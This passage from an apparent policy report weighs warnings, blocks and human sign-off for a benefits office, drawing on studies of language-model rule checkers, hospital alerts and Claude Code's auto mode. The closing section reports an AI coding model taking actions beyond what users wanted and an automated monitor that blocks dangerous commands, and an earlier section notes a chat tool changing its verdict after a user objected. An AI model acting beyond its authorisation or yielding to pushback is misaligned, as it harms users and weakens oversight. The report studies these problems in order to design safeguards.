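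The benefits office needs all three, but the research has covered them unevenly. López and Hildebrandt reviewed 46 studies published up to September 2017 and found that most dealt with the design, while few dealt with live cases or logs. Most offered concepts and prototypes, did not involve the legal staff who would use the tools, and made no provision for changes in the law. People still did most of the work of turning legal text into formal rules by hand. Some of this has since changed in Denmark, where public bodies now widely use a set of tools from López and Hildebrandt's own project.

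### Checks made by language models

Language models can take over some of that handwork. In Kim and colleagues' system, for example, a model translates the rule into code before any cases arrive, and ordinary software then applies it. For each provision, the model writes a condition for when the provision applies, another for when a case complies, and any effects on other provisions. A second prompt is used to score the code, and the model revises it.

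The alternative is to give the model the rule and the case together and ask for a verdict. Kim and colleagues show how this can fail on dates. A Korean agency passed facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. The law required people to be able to look up such details at any time. The model found that the agency had published them and concluded that it had complied, ignoring the 16-month delay. A model that checked refusals might make the same mistake by finding a letter on file and not counting the days.

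Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring step shows that the translated code is well formed, but not that it keeps the meaning of the law. A person who knows the rule still has to approve the translation, as with any other coded rule. But they only have to approve it once, in a form they can test, whereas they would have to check a separate verdict for every case.

Measurements of direct verdicts vary widely, partly because of faults in the tests. On 96 US tax questions, Xiao and Cai found that the published marking program accepted only 8 or 9 answers from each of three models. The program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars. After they corrected it, it accepted between 87 and 91 of the same answers for each model. On the 300 longer tax cases, again after correction, GPT6 Luna got 261 right, Haiku 5.5 got 224 and Gemma 4 got 220. None of these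 was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best models would probably score higher.

Even the higher scores need careful reading, because the marking of the 96 questions accepts answers within about 10 per cent of the correct amount. The mother of two's recorded income of 2,310 was 5 per cent above the limit of 2,200, so an error small enough to be marked correct could change her result.

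Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) reported much lower figures in *DeonticBench*, with a best score of 44.4 per cent on 35 tax cases. But they had picked those cases for difficulty, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that wrong answers were far more common than failures to produce a usable answer, and this finding may hold for longer than the scores. An office therefore cannot count on a model to return "cannot tell" when it should.

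A model's accuracy can also change without notice. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's accuracy on their insurance cases rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent under the same model name. An office that had tested the model in March would have been running a different check in April. When Simpson and colleagues reworded another model's instructions to fix its errors, wrongful rejections fell from 7 to 4 in 68 cases, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared. They work for a company with a competing rule engine, so they have an interest in such results, but silent updates are a risk regardless.

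A model's accuracy can also depend on what else is in its prompt. Xiao and Cai asked the three models how much of a bankrupt couple's property would remain available to creditors in each of 69 cases. Given only the rules and facts, all three answered every case correctly. When the prompt also included intermediate amounts, some of them wrong, Haiku 5.5 answered only 50 cases correctly. A benefits office that uses one model to check another's recommendation should therefore probably give the checking model the claim and the rules, but not the first model's calculations.

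### A model that warns and a person who decides

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a company's staff find and query its data in ordinary language. Each dataset has an owner and written terms of use. When someone requests access and states a purpose, a language model compares the purpose with the terms and with company policy, and writes warnings about possible breaches, such as a misuse of personal data. The owner reads the warnings and approves or rejects the request.

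The model advises on requests for access, though owners can let the software approve requests for non-sensitive data without human review. Once a user has access, the model also checks the purpose of each query and can block it. In the demonstration, a user with valid access to customer data asked for a list of top customers for a luxury email campaign, and the system refused to run the query because the terms did not allow that use.

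Tonnarelli and colleagues did not measure how often the warnings or blocks were right. They showed the system to an audience and surveyed 16 people. Ten said they could accept small, rare errors in production, and three wanted almost none. Some respondents also said language models should not make security decisions at all. Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) partly address this concern in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* by applying fixed rules early in the process and denying access by default.

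### Ready-made compliance checkers

Organisations can also use checkers built by others. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools, most of them questionnaires, that tell companies how the EU's AI Act applies to their systems. They concluded that the tools are useful only for early orientation, and one of their main reasons was that many oversimplify the law.

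For example, the Act's ban on real-time biometric identification applies to police use in public places. In one tool, users answer whether their system performs "real-time biometric identification", and anyone who says yes learns that their system is prohibited. A company with a lawful private use can get past the question only by giving a false answer, because the tool reduces a legal test with several conditions to a single yes or no. Another tool avoids this problem by including the police and the public place in the question.

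The tools were also better at sorting systems into risk classes than at checking what the law then requires. Ten of the 12 covered the articles on prohibited and high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each article on matters such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight, where an answer depends on evidence about how the organisation works. None checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chat-based tool classified the same system as prohibited or high-risk depending on the underlying model, and in another conversation changed its classification after the user objected.

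Tao and colleagues did not determine the correct legal answer for every result, so their study gives no error rate, but it does show a mistake the benefits office could easily repeat. If the office's software asks caseworkers to tick "the claimant has had enough time", the check will always run and produce a result, but the caseworker will have done the reasoning and the software will have checked only whether the box was ticked.

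### How many flags are right

Suppose the office handles 400 cases a day and uses a language model to flag unclear letters. In 2 per cent of cases, the letter breaks the rule. The model catches 90 per cent of the bad letters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. Each day it would flag about 7 bad letters and 20 good ones, because good letters are so much more common.

| Each day | 5% of good letters flagged | 1% of good letters flagged |
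|---|---|---|
| Bad letters flagged (90% of 8) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Good letters flagged (out of 392) | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| All flags | 26.8 | 11.1 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 65% |

With the 5 per cent rate, a caseworker who opens a flag will find nothing wrong almost three times out of four, and people who get many false alarms tend to stop reading them. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent cuts the work by more than half and makes most flags correct, but it catches no more bad letters. At either rate, the model fails to flag 0.8 bad letters a day, or about four in a working week.

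In tests by Kim and colleagues, a small model that applied the AI Act directly found 96 per cent of violations, but its scores imply that only about 30 per cent of its flags were right. When the same model worked through coded rules, it found 84.5 per cent of violations, and about 98 per cent of its flags were right. On 406 real decisions by South Korea's data protection authority, about 42 per cent of the coded version's flags were right. The share of correct flags depends on how common violations were in each test set, so an office with a 2 per cent violation rate should expect different figures.

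Estimates of staff time depend on the same numbers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a system in which staff check AI flags before a state pays food benefits. In the typical state, choosing cases by statistical risk score alone took about seven times as much staff time as combining the scores with AI flags. The simulation assumes that 80 per cent of flags are right and that the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file, but nobody has yet measured either figure for such a system. With only 2 per cent of cases in breach, the benefits office would need a check that wrongly flags about 0.4 per cent of good cases to match those figures. A check of the file also cannot flag income from a job that the claimant never mentioned.

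### Rules that leave room for discretion

Critics of coded rules object that they remove discretion the drafters intended. Drafters often write "normally" or "a reasonable time" on purpose, because they know they cannot foresee every case. A programmer who must write a definite condition will tend to code the usual case and drop the rest.

Xiao and Cai describe a policy for handling accounts suspected of faking web traffic. For a medium risk, the default is to suspend the account, but investigators may give a warning instead if their assessment supports it. Of the 89 medium-risk cases in the data, 50 ended in suspension and 39 in a warning. A check that coded only the default would mark all 39 warnings as breaches, although the policy allows warnings. The data do not record whether each warning was justified, so a check could not identify the unjustified ones either.

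The usual reply is that engineers can code an exception as a referral to a person. The software can accept the default and send any other choice to a senior investigator, with the reasons, so it doesn't have to decide whether a warning is justified. The 14-day check handles a claimant's early reply the same way. Coding the exception can also help, because each referral leaves a record, and managers can see how often staff use their discretion and for whom.

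This answers much of the objection, but only for exceptions that leave some trace in the data. A claimant who spent the two weeks in hospital may have sent no reply and had no letter returned, so the check would allow her refusal on 16 June. The office therefore also needs to let caseworkers pause any case and ask for a decision, even if the software has not flagged it. A referral also takes longer than the default, so busy staff may choose the default just to save time.

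The office can protect some discretion through the way it uses the result. The procedure sets 14 days as a minimum, so a caseworker can allow 30. The caseworker keeps that choice if PASS only permits a refusal. But if the office programs the system to draft a refusal automatically on day 15, the minimum becomes the standard period for everyone, although nobody has changed the rule.

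## Warnings, blocks and overrides

When a check finds a problem, the software can warn the caseworker or stop the case. The benefits office has to choose one for each check, and both can hurt claimants. Staff may click past a correct warning, and a block may hold up a case that should have gone ahead.

### Soft stops, hard stops and overrides

A soft stop is a warning that the user can get past alone, by dismissing or answering it. A hard stop is a block that the user either cannot pass at all or can pass "only with the external override of a third party" (Powers and colleagues, 2018, quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*). Powers and colleagues used this distinction in their review of 32 articles about hard stops in hospital software. They also describe passive alerts, which display information and need no response.

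Suppose a caseworker must tick a box saying "the claimant had 14 days to reply" before continuing past the refusal screen. This is a soft stop because the caseworker can tick the box without anyone else's agreement, though it can feel like a block. Some writers use the terms more loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, for example, counts an alert as a hard stop if the prescriber must respond before moving on. An office that buys software with "hard stops" should therefore ask who can get past them.

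An override is a recorded decision to go against a recommendation or to proceed despite a failed check, and the difference matters. A caseworker who awards a claim that the system recommended refusing overrides a recommendation, which may be a sign that she read the file carefully. She overrides a check if she issues a refusal on day nine even though it fails the 14-day check. In research on hospital alerts, "override" usually means that a doctor dismissed a warning.

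### Why the evidence comes from hospitals

The best trials of warnings and blocks come from the software that doctors use to order drugs and tests. A hospital can randomly assign its doctors to different versions of an alert, and the software records each order and what the doctor did next.

Most of these systems use fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact, rather than AI. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), searched the literature up to April 2023 and still described AI mainly as a way to improve such alerts in future.

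Some of the findings should still apply to a benefits office. How busy people react to an interruption probably depends more on how easily they can dismiss it than on how the software produced it. A block with a slow exception process will cause delays in any workplace.

The error rates of prescribing alerts do not apply to AI recommendations, because a language model makes different mistakes from a list of drug pairs. Doctors see an alert after they have chosen an order, so it is easiest to dismiss it, whereas caseworkers see an AI recommendation before they have decided anything, which makes accepting it easiest. High override rates in hospitals are therefore no reason to expect caseworkers to resist bad recommendations.

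### Two trials in Pennsylvania

Patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested whether a near-block would stop clinicians from ordering both drugs, in a trial that Penn Medicine, the university's health system, has described.

They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to an intervention or control group. In the intervention group, anyone who ordered both drugs saw a message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past this block by entering in the order that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". In Powers and colleagues' terms, it was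 a soft stop for the pneumonia exception, which clinicians could claim on their own, and a hard stop for everything else. The control group kept the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned clinicians who had ordered both drugs.

The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the near-block group and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. But the trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the near-block group who needed immediate treatment had it delayed. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

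The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would obviously work, so withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It allowed the trial to go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm.

The measure of success was also flawed because it counted every abandoned order as a good result, including any for patients who needed both drugs. Some of the four delays may therefore have counted as successes. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. The hospitals dropped the near-block and had a pharmacist call the prescriber instead (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016).

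The same group tested a milder alert for warfarin ordered with NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a custom alert that required a response or the ordinary passive alert. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, lists the required response as a "reason for override", which makes the custom alert a soft stop.

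Clinicians gave the desired response to 25 per cent of the custom alerts (114 of 464) and 28 per cent of the passive ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16. The trial found no benefit from requiring a reason, but it was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

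The two trials suggest that phoning a colleague is much more effective than typing a reason, which may achieve nothing, but they involved different drugs and control groups. Strom regarded the antibiotic's interaction as one of the very few that really matter, so clinicians may have been readier to back down.

### What the reviews found

Four of the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed compared hard stops with soft stops directly, and three found that hard stops worked better. In the fourth, on reminders to renew patient-restraint orders, both worked better than no alert, and neither outperformed the other. Only ten of the 32 articles reported on users' experience, and no study compared rates of adverse events under the two kinds of alert.

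A block can work much better than an alert when it suits the task. At the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group in Ohio, doctors often ordered laboratory tests that a patient had already had. Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) reported in *Reducing duplicate testing* that a block stopped 92.3 per cent of the duplicates, while an alert that doctors could dismiss stopped 42.6 per cent. To get past the block, a doctor had to phone the laboratory and justify the test. Procop (2014) had earlier counted 11,790 blocked tests over two years and found no reports of harm to patients.

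The clinic used the block at its main campus and only dismissible alerts at its regional hospitals, so differences between the sites may explain some of the gap. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, in Today's Hospitalist, attributes the choice of alerts to two features of the regional hospitals. They had no process for granting exceptions, and many of their doctors wrote orders on paper for a clerk to enter. Procop did not want a clerk or nurse caught between the doctor and the block. A warning has a similar problem, because a clerk who sees it usually cannot change the decision.

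The most recent large review of prescribing alerts is more positive than the Pennsylvania trials. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Benefits were less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in studies without random assignment (50 of 56), which cannot easily separate the effect of an alert from other changes at the same hospital. Most studies fell short of the review's quality criteria, and none of the randomised trials tested a passive alert.

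Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. The Pennsylvania near-block improved prescribing but failed on patient outcomes, which shows why the first can't be used as a measure of the second. AHRQ found moderate evidence that such systems reduce medication errors and low-strength evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. It also found that figures for benefits and harms generally come from different studies, which makes the net benefit hard to calculate.

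### What an override rate shows

Bell and colleagues cite an older range of 49 to 96 per cent for the share of drug safety alerts that clinicians override. A high rate may mean that most of the warnings were wrong, although people often quote such figures as proof that staff ignore warnings. If 90 of 100 warnings are false alarms, a careful doctor should override those 90.

To tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, someone has to examine a sample of overridden warnings and judge each one. Researchers seldom report these judgments. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three gave the share of overrides that were appropriate or inappropriate. Most reported simpler measures, such as the number of alerts or the override rate.

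Warnings tend to be right more often when they use facts about the particular case. AHRQ found that the share of relevant alerts varied tenfold and was higher when alerts used data about the patient. In Bell and colleagues' review, alerts based on the patient's laboratory results improved prescribing in nine of 11 studies, while alerts about drug interactions did so in only five of ten. A message such as "the letter went out nine days ago" is therefore likely to do more good than a reminder of the 14-day rule on every refusal.

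Even specific alerts need complete data. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for blood-thinning drugs in which 16 of 243 alerts were false because information was missing.

### Ticking a box or asking a colleague

Two hospitals in Michigan tried self-declaration first and a second person's approval later. They wanted to reduce testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Their test was sensitive enough to detect the bacterium in people who carried it without being ill. Testing patients who lacked the right symptoms could therefore inflate the number of reported infections, for which the hospitals faced financial penalties.

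From October 2019, doctors ordering a *Clostridioides difficile* test had to confirm that the patient had passed at least three loose stools in 24 hours without laxatives. Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) call this a hard stop in *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing*, but doctors could confirm it without anyone else's approval, so it was a soft stop. The requirement reduced testing by 28 per cent, after adjustment for pandemic waves and length of stay. Testing then rose by about 6 per cent a month. Growth at that rate would cancel the reduction in roughly six months, but the estimate is uncertain and the true increase may have been close to zero.

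From August 2020, the hospitals also required approval from an infectious disease specialist for any test ordered after the patient's third day. A specialist was on call day and night. Wang and colleagues attribute a further 42 per cent reduction to this step.

The study is consistent with the idea that asking a colleague for approval is a stronger control than ticking a box, but it covers only one hospital system and has no comparison group. Approval was added after the tick-box, so the second figure shows the added effect of approval, not what it would do alone. The pandemic also began partway through the study and changed both the mix of patients and the amount of testing, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all of its effect.

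The 42 per cent drop in total testing is also surprisingly large. Only tests ordered after the third day needed approval, and these made up about a third of all tests over the whole study. Refusing late tests could hardly explain the whole drop, so doctors probably ordered fewer early tests too, or something else changed at the same time.

Infections also did not clearly fall as testing fell. The rate of reported hospital infections was 22 per cent lower after specialist approval began, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate fell by 95 per cent only in the third stage, when the hospitals began confirming positive results with a second, less sensitive test and so counted fewer cases. Wang and colleagues did not assess whether the tests that doctors stopped ordering had been unnecessary.

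### Choosing how strict to be

A hard stop does more good than a soft stop when staff would otherwise dismiss correct warnings and the consequences would be serious. It does more damage when the check is often wrong and exceptions take a long time. For each case that a check flags, a hard stop is the better choice if

> *p* × *d* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Here *p* is the share of flags that are correct, and *d* is the share of correct warnings that staff would dismiss under a soft stop. *W* is the average harm when staff dismiss a correct warning and the case goes through, and *B* is the average harm from wrongly blocking a case. *B* depends heavily on how fast someone can grant an exception, because a week's wait may do a great deal of harm even where an hour's wait does almost none.

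The Cleveland block did well on this criterion because a repeated test is usually unnecessary, a doctor who needed one could phone the laboratory, and a short wait rarely mattered. In Pennsylvania, wrongly allowing an order could cause bleeding, but wrongly blocking one could leave a patient without urgent treatment, so even a few wrong blocks were unacceptable.

The benefits office can apply the same test to its 14-day rule and its check for unclear letters. Suppose staff would dismiss half of all correct warnings, a wrongful refusal leaves a family without money for 30 days, and a team leader grants exceptions within a day. Suppose also that one in five refusals that break the 14-day rule is wrong, because the missing document would have changed the result, and that one in ten refusals after an unclear letter is wrong. These figures are invented, but the letter check's accuracy is the 27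 per cent worked out earlier.

| For every 100 flags | 14-day check | Letter check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 98 | 27 |
| Right flags that staff dismiss under a soft stop | 49 | 13.5 |
| Wrongful refusals that follow | 9.8 | 1.35 |
| Days families spend without money | 294 | about 41 |
| Good cases that a hard stop would hold | 2 | 73 |
| Days those cases wait for an exception | 2 | 73 |

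The 14-day check should be a hard stop. Even if nobody granted exceptions and both good cases waited the full 14 days, the delay would total 28 days, while a soft stop would lead to 294 days without money. The letter check should be a soft stop, because a hard stop would cause more waiting than it prevented.

For letters, the block would look better if a team leader could answer requests for exceptions within an hour, because the waiting would fall to about nine working days. But the check wrongly flags about 20 letters a day, and at ten minutes each, the team leader would spend more than three hours a day clearing them. The office would do better to improve the check first.

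The calculation is rough because it treats a day's wait for a decision as equal to a day without money, which is usually worse. It also assumes that a hard stop catches every bad case, but in Pennsylvania, clinicians reordered the drug after 43 per cent of the near-block alerts. The calculation is mainly useful for making the office write down its assumptions. The office can then run the check for a few weeks, recording what it would have flagged without showing anyone, and replace the guess for *p* with a measurement.

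### Emergency access

Sooner or later, a hard stop will block a case that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. Emergency access lets an authorised person pass the block immediately and account for it afterwards. Hospitals have a similar arrangement, called "breaking the glass", for opening restricted patient records.

The benefits office will rarely need emergency access for refusals, since a delayed refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken one. But suppose a claimant faces an eviction hearing on Friday and needs a formal decision she can appeal before then. Ben has signed her refusal, but Carla and Dev are both away, so nobody can give the second signature. The duty manager reads the file, agrees that the claim fails, and uses emergency access to record the refusal with one signature.

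Only a few named managers should be able to override a block, and at least one of them should be at work whenever the office makes decisions. The manager must log in personally and must not have drafted or signed the refusal. Each override should apply to one check on one case, so that a manager who overrides the second-signature rule does not also switch off the 14-day check.

The manager should record why the case could not wait and why the normal route was unavailable. An entry such as "Eviction hearing on Friday, both second officers absent until Monday" gives a reviewer two facts to verify, whereas "Urgent" is too vague to assess later. The recording service should store the entry as an override of the check rather than as a second signature, which would suggest that the normal procedure had been followed.

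As soon as the manager uses the power, the software should notify someone who had no part in the case, such as the head of quality. On Monday, Carla or Dev reads the file as if the refusal were still a draft, and if the reviewer disagrees with the decision, the office corrects it. The review needs a deadline and a person responsible for it, because once the refusal is in the record, nothing else prompts anyone to look at it again.

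Managers should also watch how often staff use emergency access. If staff use it 15 times in a month, and 12 of those times they give the second officer's absence as a reason, the office needs an additional second officer. If nobody has used it for a year, staff may not know it exists, and a short drill would show whether it still works.

### Workarounds

People who cannot get past a block, or find it too slow, often look for a way round it. Ten studies in Powers and colleagues' review covered users' experience, and three of them found that staff accepted hard stops poorly. In one, described by TechTarget, a hospital made doctors state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a standard note. Documentation did not improve, and doctors reported avoiding the standard note. In another, the researchers suspected staff of entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered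 the block. In the third, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many took the fastest route through it even when this produced inaccurate or contradictory records.

False entries can do more damage than a missed step, because a blank field at least shows that information is missing. If a caseworker cannot find the posting date of a letter and the screen will not accept a blank, she may type a date that satisfies the 14-day check. The refusal then goes through, and the record falsely shows that the claimant had the full reply period.

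The office can prevent much of this through design. The posting date should come from the post room's scanner, so that caseworkers never have to type it. Where someone must enter a fact by hand, the form should include a "not known" option that sends the case to a colleague for help. The software should require a reason only where someone will read it, because staff soon learn when typing a full stop is enough.

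Before making a check stricter, it also helps to ask staff why they avoid it. A workaround may mean that staff are careless, that the check is wrong or that exceptions take too long. In the studies where users accepted hard stops well, researchers credited involving users, redesigning the stops repeatedly and responding quickly to feedback. One study suggested that users accepted its hard stops because they rarely appeared.

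Some false entries leave a pattern, such as many typed posting dates exactly 15 days before the refusal. Under the 14-day rule, that is the shortest gap allowed between posting the letter and refusing the claim. Some of these dates will be genuine, because caseworkers often submit a refusal on the first day the software allows it. An auditor can compare a sample with the post room's log to find out how many are false.

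## When a sign-off is a real review

Most of the value of Ben's signature on a refusal depends on whether he would have noticed a mistake in it. An approval gate cannot show this, although it can prove that he signed before the refusal took effect.

### Four premises

The case for mandatory sign-off rests on four premises:

1. The signer looks at the case itself and not only at the recommendation.
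2. A signer who looks can detect an error.
3. A signer who detects an error has the time and the authority to disagree.
4. Disagreement changes the outcome.

A wrong refusal stops at the gate only if all four hold, so the share that the gate stops is a product:

> share stopped = P(looks) × P(detects, having looked) × P(disagrees, having detected) × P(outcome changes, after disagreement)

If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, the gate stops about 66 per cent of the wrong refusals (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If signers look at only half the files and the other steps work as before, it stops about 36 per cent, and better training cannot help with the files they don't open.

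### Bulk refusals at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors refuse claims without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Company documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

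At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each. The average probably comes from dividing the time spent on a batch by the number of claims in it, but even so, the doctors had no time to look at individual files. Patients could not tell this from their letters. One patient whose insurer refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test received a letter with the signature of a medical director who had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

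Cigna disputes much of this. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that the system, called PxDx, is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. After a second suit was filed in Connecticut, a Cigna spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the complaint seemed to rest on an article "riddled with factual errors and misinformation".

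The insurer refused the vitamin D test as not "medically necessary", which is a medical judgement. The patient's doctor had suspected a deficiency and the test confirmed it, so the patient's records contained relevant facts. The practice could be defended where a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. A doctor who reads the file can then add nothing, and an automatic compliance check would do the job without the pretence of a medical review.

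No court has yet decided whether the doctors' clicks amounted to review. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six named plaintiffs because Cigna had given evidence that it sends a separate letter for every PxDx refusal, and these three had received none. The judge let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that a reading of the plan under which "a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

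Two plaintiffs remain. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should proceed as a class action, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to reply. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027.

### Automation bias

A signer who does open the file may still follow a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In its review of research on people, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Caseworkers who sign refusals mainly risk errors of commission, since the system has already recommended refusing.

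An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers scored 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even they got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

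People defer to other people's advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a further experiment in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. In the benefits office, Dev may therefore rely on Ben's signature much as Ben relies on the recommendation, in which case their two signatures will catch fewer errors than two independent readings would.

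Other research points to a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a 2017 analysis that combined studies in areas such as reading heart traces and giving drugs. The analysis found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. Of the nine, those that also did this found much weaker evidence of bias. Several of the rest recruited online workers who earn more by finishing quickly, so they had little reason to check.

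The mammogram readers were also experts on a familiar task, so expertise alone does not protect people. Effort seems to matter as well. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

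AI advice can mislead people in particular cases and still help them on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, though doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. An office should look at average accuracy to judge whether its system improves decisions. But a safeguard is needed only when the system is wrong, so the office has to look at those cases to learn whether its signers are one.

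### A dangerous command in every session

The largest recent test of approval prompts comes from software development. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI model writes and runs code on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer for permission before each command that could do harm. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, a second AI model checks each command and blocks those it judges dangerous.

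Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it had no effect. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

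The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
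| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the automated check both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, which is about half a percentage point more than the check alone. This assumes that people would be just as attentive with the check in place. They might be less attentive because they trust it, or more attentive if it spared them most of the prompts.

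The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, catching 5.2 per cent of them compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. A second reviewer, whether a person or a program, adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

The testers clearly showed approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many things in a row. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the timing, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster. Only a large difference of that kind would explain the whole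 drop.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with this. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though that alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the program presents for a whole piece of work. About half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

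The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The experiment has limits too. The testers' own work was not at risk, and the planted errors were all commands whose danger was visible in their text. The headline comparison also leaves out how often the automated check blocks harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post about a previous version, put that rate at 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions. That version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the model had gone beyond what the user wanted.

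Anthropic was also testing its own product, which is more useful to customers if it can work longer without interruption. It still advises people to personally review the model's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business's customers rely on. This advice is compatible with the 13.6 per cent, because someone who approves one important change a week is in a different position from someone who answers fifty prompts in an afternoon.

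### From coding prompts to decisions about people

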